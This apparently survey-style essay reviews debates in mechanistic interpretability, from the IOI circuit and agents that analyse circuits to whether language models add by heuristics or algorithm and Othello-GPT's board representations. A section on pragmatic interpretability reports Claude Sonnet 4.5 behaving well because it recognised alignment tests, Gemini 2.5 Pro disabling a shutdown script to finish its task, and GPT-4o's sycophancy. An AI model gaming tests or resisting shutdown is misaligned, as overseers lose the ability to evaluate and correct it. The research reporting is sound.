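*Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object*, a post that accompanied the IOI paper, acknowledges that the researchers picked IOI largely because it is a crisp, algorithmic task, and that it is probably unrepresentative of how easy interpretability is in general. They expected an algorithmic task to need discrete steps, which are more likely to leave discrete parts in the network. Choosing tasks this way favours the view that networks learn compact algorithms.

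Researchers can answer the charge by explaining a network whose task somebody else chose. Casper set two such challenges. He trained a small image classifier and a one-layer transformer on labels produced by hidden rules, and asked people to recover the rules. Casper's *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* reports that researchers solved the first. For the transformer, they explained how the network worked but did not find the rule, and Casper, with some reservations, counted this as a solution. So researchers can explain some networks trained on tasks they did not choose. But both networks were tiny and both rules were short programs, so his complaint about the kind of task still applies.

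The modular addition network is a better answer to that complaint, because knowing an easy solution to the task did not reveal the network's solution. The obvious program adds the two numbers and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more, while the network used cosines at five frequencies.

### Starting from a real failure

A more direct test is to start with a behaviour that matters and see whether the methods still work. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to carry out tasks on live websites. At each step the agent received a list of the actions available on the page and had to choose one. Of the 2,071 actions it took over 300 episodes, 32.6% were not on the list. For instance, when it had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's website, it tried to type into a search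 box that was not listed.

Simple tools did fairly well. Before the model had written anything, a probe could predict from its state whether it was about to invent an action. Given one invented and one valid action, the probe ranked them correctly about 80% of the time, where chance is 50%. Pushing the model's state along the direction the probe found corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones.

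The search for a circuit went badly. The best combination of strengthened attention heads and weakened MLPs fixed only 8.9% of the invented actions. Activation patching was also hard to apply, because it needs two prompts that differ in one controlled way, and steps on two websites differ in almost everything. Aghzal and colleagues tried to make matching pairs by deleting the model's chosen action from the list. The model then invented an action in only 38% of cases, and after a single step the two runs had diverged too much to compare.

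Patching showed that the list of actions influences the choice far more than the task description does, but it did not show which property of the list causes the model to choose wrongly. The relevant part of the prompt also varied, because in half of the valid steps the agent had used the same value before and could recover it from its history when the researchers corrupted the list.

This is one kind of failure in one fairly small model, so it can't show how common tidy circuits are. But it does support the selection argument. Narrow tasks have matched prompts, a known position for each piece of information and a single step to explain, and the standard methods worked poorly when these were missing.

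### Looking where the light is

The IOI team called their approach "streetlight interpretability" because they studied a behaviour they could already see clearly and left aside all those they were unaware of. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) discusses the problem under the same name, along with flaws in circuit discovery that starts from a chosen task. Nanda and Casper are both among its many authors, so the criticism no longer comes only from outsiders.

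The streetlight effect also applies after researchers have chosen a task, as with the neuron maps in the arithmetic study. A band on a map is easy to spot, but a neuron that slightly promotes hundreds of unrelated answers produces a map that looks like noise.

In a footnote to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind describes networks as having some legible structure that drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy heuristics that also matter for performance. The team thinks the field has succeeded by concentrating on the legible part and has made little progress on the rest. The IOI researchers likewise suspected that most behaviours of language models consist of huge numbers of correlations and heuristics spread over many components. A sceptic can therefore accept that a network is a bag of heuristics and still deny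 that people will be able to understand most of them.

Defenders can reply that researchers can measure how much they have not explained. One measure is faithfulness, though the result depends on how strict the test is. In the original test, the 26 heads of the IOI circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. One of the researchers later applied causal scrubbing, a stricter method that also replaces activity inside the circuit wherever the explanation implies that doing so should make no difference. The explanation then preserved an average of 50% of the logit difference with no restrictions on the MLPs, and 22% when the test allowed only direct interactions between the circuit's heads. Both figures varied widely from prompt to prompt.

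*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 online dialogue, opens with a participant who gives this kind of shortfall as a main reason for scepticism. The participant argues that if current explanations account for little of a model's performance, the field is probably far from its larger goals. The arithmetic circuit in Llama3-8B looks better, with an average faithfulness of 0.96. But it contains whole MLP layers, and a high score doesn't mean that anyone understands everything in them.

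### The cost in expert labour

Casper's third complaint was that the field solves easy problems in one of the least scalable ways, with a lot of work by human experts. He thought the hard part was forming a hypothesis about the mechanism. A person can do this quickly for a toy task, so researchers had avoided the problem. For a complicated behaviour, a person or a machine has to work out a program from the network's parameters, and computer scientists know that writing programs automatically from examples, or translating them between languages, is difficult.

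Belinkov, who has spent years on this kind of research, said similarly in his 2025 talk that even simple tasks and small models still took a lot of work after at least 40 years of published research. Meanwhile, people rely on language models for complex tasks, and the models still make mistakes such as saying that half a decade is 2.5 years. In July 2026, the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* noted that most detailed circuit analyses still concerned small models, narrow tasks or synthetic benchmarks.

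Belinkov's answer was to automate the work, partly with AI agents, and to improve the underlying algorithms and evaluations. If agents can analyse circuits cheaply and reliably, the objection about labour becomes much weaker.

### Agents that analyse circuits

Belinkov and others tested this idea in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* in March 2026. Researchers already had automatic methods for finding which components belong to a circuit, so the team used an agent to work out what each component does. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released in 2025.

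For each attention head or MLP, the agent received 20 prompts from the task and some initial measurements. It then went through a loop:

1. Study the latest results.
2. Propose three to five hypotheses about what the component does.
3. Choose new experiments, using attention patterns, the logit lens or activation patching, and write new prompts if necessary.
4. Repeat until one hypothesis seems good enough, and write a short description.

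This took an average of 4.5 rounds and about 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped components with similar descriptions, as human researchers had done with the name movers and other heads in IOI.

The team compared the results with six published analyses. Two covered IOI, in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. The other four covered the greater-than task, completing acronyms, recalling the colours of objects, and tracking which object is in which box. GPT-5 judged whether each of the agent's descriptions matched a published one and, if so, which.

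The agent did reasonably well but usually fell short of a perfect match. A simpler system, which gave Claude a fixed set of results and asked for an explanation in one pass, did about as well. Designing its own experiments therefore gave the agent no consistent advantage on this measure, even though the experiments were sensible. For example, it tested whether an IOI head still worked when the sentence involved talking to somebody instead of giving them something.

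The researchers then found that the comparison was unreliable because some of the human answers were doubtful. One study had labelled a head in Pythia-160M a "previous token head", but on 150 samples of ordinary text the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. When the agent disagreed with a published label, either could have been wrong.

Another problem was that Claude, like GPT-5, could describe the IOI circuit from memory, without seeing any data. The team could easily have missed this, because during the experiments Claude never mentioned recognising the task and mostly avoided the published terms. To see how much Claude relied on memory, they mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. Performance barely changed until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, and then it fell sharply. Claude must have been using the evidence to some extent,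 since shuffling the results would not have affected pure recall. But its steady performance before the drop could reflect either memory or an ability to interpret noisy results.

The team proposed a check that needs no human answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. The researchers used the size of the change as the distance between two heads, then scored each grouping from −1 to 1 by how close heads were to others in their group compared with heads outside it. Random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18 on the five tasks tested. The human experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. By this measure, the agent finds some real structure, but even the experts' groups are not very distinct.

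These results address only part of the labour objection. An agent can do much of the work on a component in a few rounds, and stronger models than Claude Opus 4.1 have appeared since. But the agent started with circuits already identified in earlier research, and the researchers could question its answers only because people had studied the same circuits by hand. When agents can produce explanations with little human labour, checking them becomes the bottleneck, and checking is hard because few cases are well understood.

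### What the work has let people do

Even if researchers could explain as many circuits as they liked, Casper would still ask what engineers could do with those explanations. He suggested that a good explanation should help people predict how a model handles new inputs, control the model by editing it, or replace it with a simpler, reverse-engineered program. He also wanted researchers to compare interpretability tools directly with simpler methods, without giving the tools extra credit for being difficult or interesting.

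The IOI study passed the first test in a small way. One of the researchers used knowledge of the circuit to think of the prompts with a repeated "Mary" that made GPT-2 answer incorrectly, and this took only about an hour.

Some critics found such results too modest. In *Why I’m Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, Daniel Tan wrote that IOI was still the most interesting circuit anyone had found in a language model, and called this "pretty damning". He wanted to know about a model's goals and beliefs, and cared about modular addition only if the insights carried over to those questions. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argued that years of effort had failed to provide insight into AI behaviour because the field rests on a flawed assumption.

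Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers several of these criticisms. He argues against the view that large networks are too complex to explain. Networks are closed, deterministic systems that humans built, so he thinks they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. He also gives three examples to counter the claim that interpretability has improved nothing. In 2013, researchers used a new method for visualising an image classifier to design a better classifier. The discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, which are an alternative to transformers. Research on how transformers represent word order helped to make today's very long inputs possible.

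The list shows that analysing networks can be useful, but it gives weaker support for studying narrow tasks. Researchers found induction heads by analysing small networks, but the work on word order counts as interpretability only in what Potts calls a broad sense. He advises the field to study problems that people care about, not just toy problems that demonstrate its methods.

Potts also concedes the most important point to the sceptics. He thinks that interpretability has not come close to making AI safer, and that most gains in safety have come from testing behaviour, adjusting training and designing software well. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, circuit analysis was not involved. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's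 risks, Potts would rely on adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such tests start to fail.

One of the direct uses Belinkov described in his talk is removing personal information from a model. His group found the neurons that promote this information, lowered the scores those neurons give to the sensitive tokens, and wrote the result back into the model's weights. The method interprets neurons in the same way as the arithmetic study, so tools that researchers refine on narrow tasks can be useful even if the findings about arithmetic are not.

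### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

The usefulness objection has also influenced people inside the field, most visibly Nanda's team. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping they would make any internal state of a model readable. It measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders could reconstruct those states from a few features. The team now thinks this measure was a mistake, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a lower error would let people do. It learned more from concrete tests. For example, its prediction that classifiers built on autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data mostly turned out to be false. The team then gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

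In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda said that the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead. Late that year, the team announced its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and Nanda (2025) presented it the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Under the new approach, researchers should start with a goal that would help advanced AI go well, choose a "proxy task" (a measurable test of progress towards that goal on today's models), and try the simplest methods first.

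The main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model never misbehaved in the company's existing alignment tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well in order to pass them. To weaken its awareness of being tested, researchers built a vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's internal state, which raised the rate of misbehaviour to about 8%. They did this with only a very partial understanding of the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple vector.

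The team could sometimes explain a model's behaviour without examining its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

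This approach leaves little room for the studies that started the field. The team thinks toy models and very small language models such as GPT-2 Small are so different from current systems that researchers can easily study quirks that don't generalise. It still thinks great projects on these models are possible, but holds them to a higher standard. It also says complete reverse engineering should continue as one bet among several.

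Some researchers think the team has drawn the wrong conclusion. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's discoveries, and that demanding practical results within ten years steers people away from fundamental science. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that if interpretability has to beat simpler methods on the same metrics, the work that survives will be the work that scores well, whether or not it explains anything. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. But it expects too many researchers to choose such work anyway, because they enjoy it.

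The team's change of direction is good evidence that experienced researchers see better uses for their time. But their reasons mostly concern how much effort the work takes and how relevant it is to safety, so the change is only weak evidence about whether the circuits found so far are correct or typical.

### What the sceptics predict

The sceptics' arguments lead to a testable prediction. If researchers find tidy mechanisms mainly because they choose tidy cases, those findings should often fail on new prompts, other tasks and larger models.

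The IOI team's results may not carry over even to new prompts. They were averages over 15 sentence templates, and the researchers thought that each template probably used a slightly different circuit. The logit difference varied by about 40% between prompts, and they had no good explanation for this. In the study of web agents, a small change to how the prompt listed the available actions removed much of the benefit of steering. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that an intervention that works on one model may not work on another.

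Defenders of narrow tasks expect the main parts, though not every detail, to recur in larger models, as induction heads did. They also expect that finding a procedure in a small model will help researchers find the one in a larger model. The sceptics deny this and expect researchers to have to start almost from scratch each time.

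## Whether language models add by heuristics or by an algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues concluded that language models add with a bag of heuristics, while Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that they do it by rotating numbers on a helix. Both studies examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and closely related eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama, so a difference between models cannot explain the disagreement. It is partly about how to describe neurons and partly about what they do.

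### One neuron, two descriptions

Suppose that when a model adds a and b, one of its neurons receives the input cos(2π(a + b − 4)/10). This input is 1 if the sum ends in 4, 0.81 if it ends in 3 or 5, 0.31 if it ends in 2 or 6, and negative otherwise. Negative inputs barely activate the neuron, so a plot of its activity against a and b shows diagonal stripes spaced ten apart along each axis.

Nikankin and colleagues would label this neuron with the heuristic "the result ends in 4". The sums that end in 4, about a tenth of the total, are exactly the ones that activate the neuron most. If the neuron also promotes answers ending in 4, it gets a perfect score in their matching procedure. Kantamneni and Tegmark would also be correct to say that the neuron reads the period-10 circle from the helix for a + b.

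Other waves match other heuristics. A wave with period 2 separates even results from odd ones, and a wave with period 5 picks out results with a particular remainder when divided by 5. A wave with period 100 looks like a range rule because it is strongest for results near one value. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such waves and that some heuristics rely on them, but regard the waves as only part of a more complex mechanism.

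The range rules give their argument some support. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula for the input to a GPT-J neuron combines straight lines with waves of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. All four periods divide 100, so adding 100 to one operand leaves the waves unchanged, and the straight lines change the input by the same amount each time. If the input is higher for a result of 165 than for 65, it must be higher still for 265. This kind of formula therefore cannot fit a neuron that fires only for results between 150 and 180, like the one Nikankin and colleagues describe for subtraction in Llama3-8B.

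This doesn't refute the helix, because Kantamneni and Tegmark tested only numbers up to 99. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 300, and only 11% of their possible additions have both operands below 100. In GPT-J, the main direction along which numbers vary has a sharp break at 100, which led Kantamneni and Tegmark to suggest that the model represents three-digit numbers in a different space. The two studies may therefore have examined partly different calculations in the same model.

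### What each account leaves unexplained

A list of separate heuristics doesn't explain why a model's representations of numbers are so regularly arranged. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix with a single period of 100 to GPT-J's representations of all numbers up to 99 except those ending in 3. The omitted numbers fell roughly where they should, with 93 between 89 and 95. In another test, the researchers fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched in its predictions for the other 20%. The helix still worked better than principal components. The heuristics study also doesn't explain how a neuron that receives two separate operands can respond to their sum.

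The helix account doesn't fully explain how a model combines two helices into one, and it fits multiplication and division less well. Nikankin and colleagues, by contrast, found heuristics for all four operations. Kantamneni and Tegmark themselves suggest that rotation could be one of several methods in the same model.

Baeumel and colleagues offer a third description, in which separate groups of neurons produce the units, tens and hundreds digits of the answer. To find the units group, they looked for neurons whose activity depended on the last digits of the two numbers being added. They then copied the group's activity from one sum into another. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. If the units group's activity from the second sum is copied into the first, the model should answer 573.

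In Llama 3 8B, these swaps produced exactly the expected mixed answer in 51% of additions for the units group, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the rates were only 15% to 33.5%. When a swap didn't completely change the answer, it tended to raise the probability of the expected answer far more than that of other mixtures.

This is good evidence that the digits are partly independent, which we would not expect from a loose collection of rules. But the groups are so large that they could contain many different mechanisms. On average, 60.3% of the neurons in each MLP layer belonged to one of the digit groups for addition, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed about 1.5%.

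Baeumel and colleagues chose the groups using only sums without a carry, then tested swaps that should introduce one. They copied the units activity from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12, into 347 + 231. The swap mostly favoured 572, which has the new last digit but no carry, over 582. The carry must therefore come from somewhere else, if the model represents it as a separate quantity at all. Mueller and colleagues had also found no clear carry in Llama and Gemma.

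### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A model can also add correctly without carrying a 1. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe an example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, part of Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. They broke the model's MLP computation into simpler features and drew an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each feature contributes to later features and to the answer. To see what a feature does, they recorded its activity at the "=" sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

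For "36 + 59 =", the graph has two main paths that run in parallel:

1. **Rough size:** features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for adding two such numbers, which in turn activates one for sums near 92.
2. **Last digit:** features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for adding two such numbers, which activates one for sums ending in 5.

Together, the two paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to the rough estimate of 92. Adding the digits without a carry would give 85, so the estimate serves the same purpose as carrying in column addition. The method works whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true answer.

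Lindsey and colleagues call the two paths heuristics, and each is one, since neither can determine the answer alone. But their combination is easy to write as an algorithm: estimate the sum, look up its last digit, and choose the nearest number that ends in that digit. The lookup needs only 55 facts, one for each pair of digits regardless of order, while a full table of two-digit sums would need thousands.

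The same features also work outside written sums. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes began at minute 6 and the model had to predict minute 45. It was also active in a table of monthly costs that rose by roughly $9,000 from $26,880, and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, and the model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

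The features can also supply an intermediate result. In the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 push the model to answer 9. Because the context shows that a multiplication follows, these features also activate others that use the 9 to reach 27. This reuse is strong evidence against memorisation of whole questions, but weaker evidence against heuristics, because a model can use a simple rule in many places. The study did not explain how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

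When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. But the attribution graph for the one-word answer in that conversation contained the same features as before. This is probably because the model learned to explain sums from people's written explanations, while training shaped its method of addition more directly. We therefore can't settle the dispute by asking a model how it adds.

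Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) warns that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what researchers see may be an artifact of the tools. Swapping the feature in the *Polymer* citation confirms one part of the last-digit path, but the description of how the paths combine is based mainly on the graph.

### Adding three long numbers

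Carries are harder to avoid when the numbers are longer. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 10,000 problems, each adding three ten-digit numbers. The model reads and writes one digit at a time from the left, so it has to work out the carry into each digit before writing the digits to the right.

For each digit of the answer, Wen and colleagues distinguish the raw sum, which is the total of the three digits in that column, from the carry, which can be 0, 1 or 2. They also define a continuous quantity called the carry potential:

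Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the raw sum of the next column to the right, r₂ is that of the column after it, and so on. The carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the carry potential for the hundreds digit is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. The hundreds add up to 5, and adding the carry gives 6, the first digit of the answer, 651.

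Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates Φ with some random error and then rounds the estimate down. Mistakes should then be common when Φ is close to a whole number and rare when it is about halfway between two. If the error has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the probability of a wrong carry is

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point and Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The researchers fitted this curve to the model's off-by-one mistakes and got a σ of about 0.05. At that level, a carry potential of 1.51 gives almost no risk of error, while 1.02 gives a risk of about 34%. The measured error rate did rise sharply near whole numbers, and the curve explained 80% of its variation (R² = 0.80).

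The model's final layer also contained the quantities this explanation requires. The table gives the accuracy of simple probes at one digit position in the middle of the answer, each tested on a balanced set of examples.

| Quantity | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| The digit the model will write | 98.81% |
| Last digit of the raw sum | 98.60% |
| Carry | 96.84% |
| Correct digit | 94.85% |
| Carry potential, rounded down | 92.08% |
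| Whether the model is about to make a mistake | 82.41% |

Probes alone don't show that the model uses these quantities, so Wen and colleagues also pushed its state along the direction from a carry of 1 to a carry of 2. For columns with a raw sum ending in 3, this changed the output from 4 to 5. When the model had made a carry mistake, a push of about 0.1 or 0.3 was enough to change the output digit, compared with about 0.5 when it had been correct. We would expect this if mistakes lie close to a boundary between two digits.

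The researchers also corrected some of the model's mistakes by reading the raw sum and the carry potential with probes, then replacing the model's digit when no plausible carry could explain it. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.26% to 89.56%. The carry is the harder part of the problem. In a separate test, combining the probe's raw sum with the true carry gave 96.0%, while combining the true raw sum with the probe's carry gave 90.5%.

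These results favour a compact procedure that the model carries out imprecisely. Nikankin and colleagues contrast Llama's imperfect accuracy with the robustness of a genuine algorithm, but an algorithm that runs on noisy quantities also makes mistakes. The evidence is limited, though, because Wen and colleagues studied mainly one model and its final layer, and did not locate the components that calculate the carry.

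### When an algorithm looks like a list of rules

The dispute also depends on what we count as an algorithm. Column addition seems different from a bag of heuristics because its steps follow an order, with each carry waiting for the one before. But a circuit can work out all the carries at once. When we add two numbers, a column receives a carry if some column to its right adds up to 10 or more and every column in between adds up to 9 or more. For three-digit numbers, this takes six checks:

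| Carry into | Any one of these is enough |
|---|---|
| Tens | Units make 10 or more |
| Hundreds | Tens make 10 or more |
| | Tens make 9 or more, units make 10 or more |
| Thousands | Hundreds make 10 or more |
| | Hundreds make 9 or more, tens make 10 or more |
| | Hundreds and tens each make 9 or more, units make 10 or more |

The checks don't depend on one another, so they can run in any order or all at once. Engineers build fast adding circuits on this principle. In theory, if each gate can take any number of inputs, the circuit needs no more layers for long numbers than for short ones. A researcher who found six neurons doing these checks in a language model could easily label them a bag of heuristics.

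A commenter on research into an Othello-playing network argued that, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, any fast method it learns may look like a mass of unrelated local checks. The commenter used a constant-depth adder as the example and proposed recognising an algorithm in a different way, taken from circuit theory. A circuit accepts inputs of only one size, so adding longer numbers requires a new circuit. If one short program can generate the circuits for all sizes, that program is the algorithm, whereas if the circuits have nothing in common, there is no single method.

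By this standard, the six checks belong to an algorithm, because the rule about columns that make 9 or 10 generates them, as well as the 55 checks needed for ten-digit numbers. But the standard must also limit the size of the circuit, because a short program can print a complete table of sums, and we would not want to call a memorised table an algorithm. A table for two ten-digit numbers would have 10²⁰ entries.

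The argument from parallel circuits weakens one inference in the heuristics study. Thousands of neurons that follow simple rules don't show that a model has no algorithm, because a parallel algorithm would also consist of simple rules. A common objection to the broader claim that neural networks contain only heuristics leads to the same conclusion. If any computation can be broken down into enough heuristics, breaking one down tells us little about what kind of computation it is.

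One critic of the broader claim wanted stricter limits on what counts as a heuristic, such as requiring each one to depend on fewer than five earlier ones. The claim's author preferred to gather more evidence before setting such limits. Sasaki and colleagues instead defined their heuristics from the task before examining any model. The Othello commenter kept the definition of a heuristic and proposed checking whether the whole list has a short description. This check seems the most useful of the three for addition, because it distinguishes between a list that follows from one rule and a list of unrelated facts, even if every item on both lists is equally simple.

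The distinction between heuristics and an algorithm is hard to apply literally, because a trained network has one fixed size. Llama3-8B receives numbers up to 1,000 as single tokens, but longer numbers are split into several tokens, which makes adding them a different problem. We can't see what circuit it would have learned if larger numbers were also single tokens. But we can test a short rule's predictions about new inputs, mistakes and neurons that nobody has examined yet.

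### New numbers and unfamiliar questions

A model that uses an algorithm should be able to add pairs of numbers it has never seen added. Researchers have tested this properly in small networks trained on modular addition, where they know which pairs they left out of training. This is much harder to test in a general language model, because its training text probably contains most sums of two small numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark show that the helix extends to numbers left out of their fit, but GPT-J had seen those numbers in training.

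Testing models on unfamiliar questions is a partial substitute. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites evidence that models which were good at ordinary addition did poorly when the problems used unfamiliar symbols, and that they did not treat A + B and B + A alike. The poor performance with new symbols might only mean that the models could not read the questions. The second result is stronger evidence for heuristics, because adding angles and column addition both give the same answer in either order, while a set of learned rules can easily cover one order better than the other. The results from Claude instead suggest an algorithm, since its addition features worked in citations and tables that look nothing like sums.

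Errors on longer numbers don't clearly distinguish heuristics from an algorithm. Heuristics learned for short numbers should fail on long ones, but a noisy algorithm should also make more errors on them, because there are more chances for a wrong carry. Qwen3-4B got 86.26% of digits right, which is compatible with either explanation.

A debate about decoding shifted text shows a similar difficulty. GPT-4 did especially well when every letter had moved 13 places, a common code online, which suggests memorisation. It also did better on small shifts than on large ones, which suggests that it was counting through the alphabet with some risk of error at each step. But a defender of heuristics replied that the same pattern would appear if the model had a set of rules for moving one letter forward and could chain them only a few times. To test this, researchers could look inside the model for separate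 parts that turn a into b, b into c, and so on.

### Predicting particular mistakes

The two views are easier to tell apart when each is used to predict which sums a model gets wrong and what it answers instead. In the heuristics study, Nikankin and colleagues found only a small difference between right and wrong answers and did not try to predict the wrong ones, so the study has not passed this test.

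Kantamneni and Tegmark explained why GPT-J's most common mistakes are 10 too low or 10 too high. The low ones are more common because the model's logits slope downwards, which favours smaller numbers. But they came up with these explanations after seeing the mistakes, and other explanations also fit. For example, if a model combined a rough estimate with a lookup of the last digit, as Claude seems to, an estimate that was off by slightly more than 5 would also make the answer wrong by exactly 10.

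Damaging one path at a time would be a better test of the two-path account. Weakening the rough estimate should produce errors in multiples of 10, and weakening the last-digit path should produce small errors. Zhou and colleagues saw this pattern when they removed slow and fast waves from a version of GPT-2-XL trained on addition. The result supports the idea that separate paths handle size and last digits, but it doesn't show whether the model uses heuristics or an algorithm, because both camps accept that a model may work this way.

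The carry potential makes the most specific predictions, and we can set it against a real rival. Baeumel's lookahead heuristic uses only the next column to predict a carry, which amounts to keeping the first term of Φ and dropping the rest. In 147 + 255, the full carry potential for the hundreds digit is 1.02 and the first term is 0.9. The heuristic therefore always misses the carry, while the noisy procedure misses it about a third of the time if σ is 0.05. Both predict trouble here, but they disagree about other sums:

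| Sum | Φ for the hundreds digit | Lookahead heuristic | Noisy procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 255 | 1.02 | Always wrong | Wrong about 34% of the time |
| 145 + 252 | 0.97 | Always right | Wrong about 27% of the time |
| 150 + 250 | 1.00 | Always right | Wrong about 50% of the time |

The noise level comes from sums much longer than these, so the exact percentages would differ here. The important question is whether a model makes mistakes when the next column alone gives the right carry. The answer can't be read directly from Wen and colleagues' error curve, because it groups sums by Φ and so mixes cases the heuristic gets right with cases it gets wrong. A simple experiment could separate them.

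### Looking for a rule behind the rules

The most direct test is to find a short rule that generates the list of heuristics. Kantamneni and Tegmark made a start by describing 4,587 neurons in GPT-J with a single type of formula, which replaces each neuron's 4,096 input weights with 27 numbers. But they fitted those 27 numbers separately for each neuron, so the description still contains over 120,000 of them. The formula limits what kinds of rule the neurons can follow but doesn't determine which rules the model needs.

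Baeumel and colleagues suggested that heuristics may be fragments of a digit-by-digit procedure. If this holds for most neurons, much of the list of heuristics would follow from a short instruction: for each column, respond to the digits that determine its result. But their evidence is preliminary, and the instruction leaves out the carry.

A stronger test would derive the rule from some of the neurons and use it to predict the others. In Claude, for example, the researchers found one feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and another for adding two numbers ending in 9. If these belong to a complete addition table, features should exist for the remaining pairs of last digits, and swapping any of them into the *Polymer* citation should change the year to match. A table that covered common sums well but had gaps elsewhere would suggest that the model learned heuristics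 one at a time.

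## What Othello networks compute, and by what rules

The dispute about addition closely resembles one about a much smaller network, which predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, starting with four discs in the centre. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) divides the rule for a legal move into three parts: the square must be empty, the new disc must flank at least one of the opponent's discs, and it must be the player's turn.

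A player flanks opposing discs by enclosing an unbroken straight line of them between the new disc and another disc of the player's own. Suppose four neighbouring squares in a row are empty, white, white and black. Black can play on the empty square, and both white discs turn black. If the fourth square were also empty, Black could not flank the white discs. Lines can also be vertical or diagonal, and one move can flip discs along several lines. A player who can't flank anything misses a turn.

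Othello suits interpretability research because the list of moves determines the board. A short program can replay any game and work out the state of every square, so researchers can automatically check a claim about a neuron on thousands of positions. The board is still hard to read off the list because a disc can change colour many times.

### Finding the board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves alone. Most later studies use a version with 8 layers and 25 million parameters, trained on 20 million games of randomly chosen legal moves. Because the moves were random, it learned which moves are legal, not which are good. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this version on 58,992 positions, and the move it rated most likely was legal in 99.94% of them.

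Li and colleagues tested whether the network internally represented the state of the board, which it had never been shown. They trained probes to predict the state of each square from the network's internal activity. Linear probes, which can only draw straight boundaries, got about 20% of squares wrong, while the best nonlinear probes got 1.7% wrong. The same kind of nonlinear probe failed on an untrained network, which suggests that the probes weren't calculating the board by themselves. The researchers also changed the network's internal activity until the probe's output matched a different board. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the new board, even when no legal game could have led to that board.

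Nanda found a simpler representation. Li and colleagues had labelled discs black or white, but Othello-GPT, which predicts moves for both players, represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A black disc on F5 is "mine" on Black's turn and "theirs" on White's. Because the representation reverses every turn, a linear probe for black discs has no consistent direction to find. With the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty", linear probes were more than 99% accurate from the end of layer 4 (the layers are numbered 0 to 7).

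Nanda could also flip a disc in the network's representation by reversing the state along a single direction. The predicted moves changed to match, although newly legal moves tended to get lower probabilities than moves that had been legal before. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, later achieved close to zero errors with similar edits, even when changing several squares at once. But they tried a range of edit strengths for each test position, so the result shows how well such edits can work more than how well an edit of fixed strength would.

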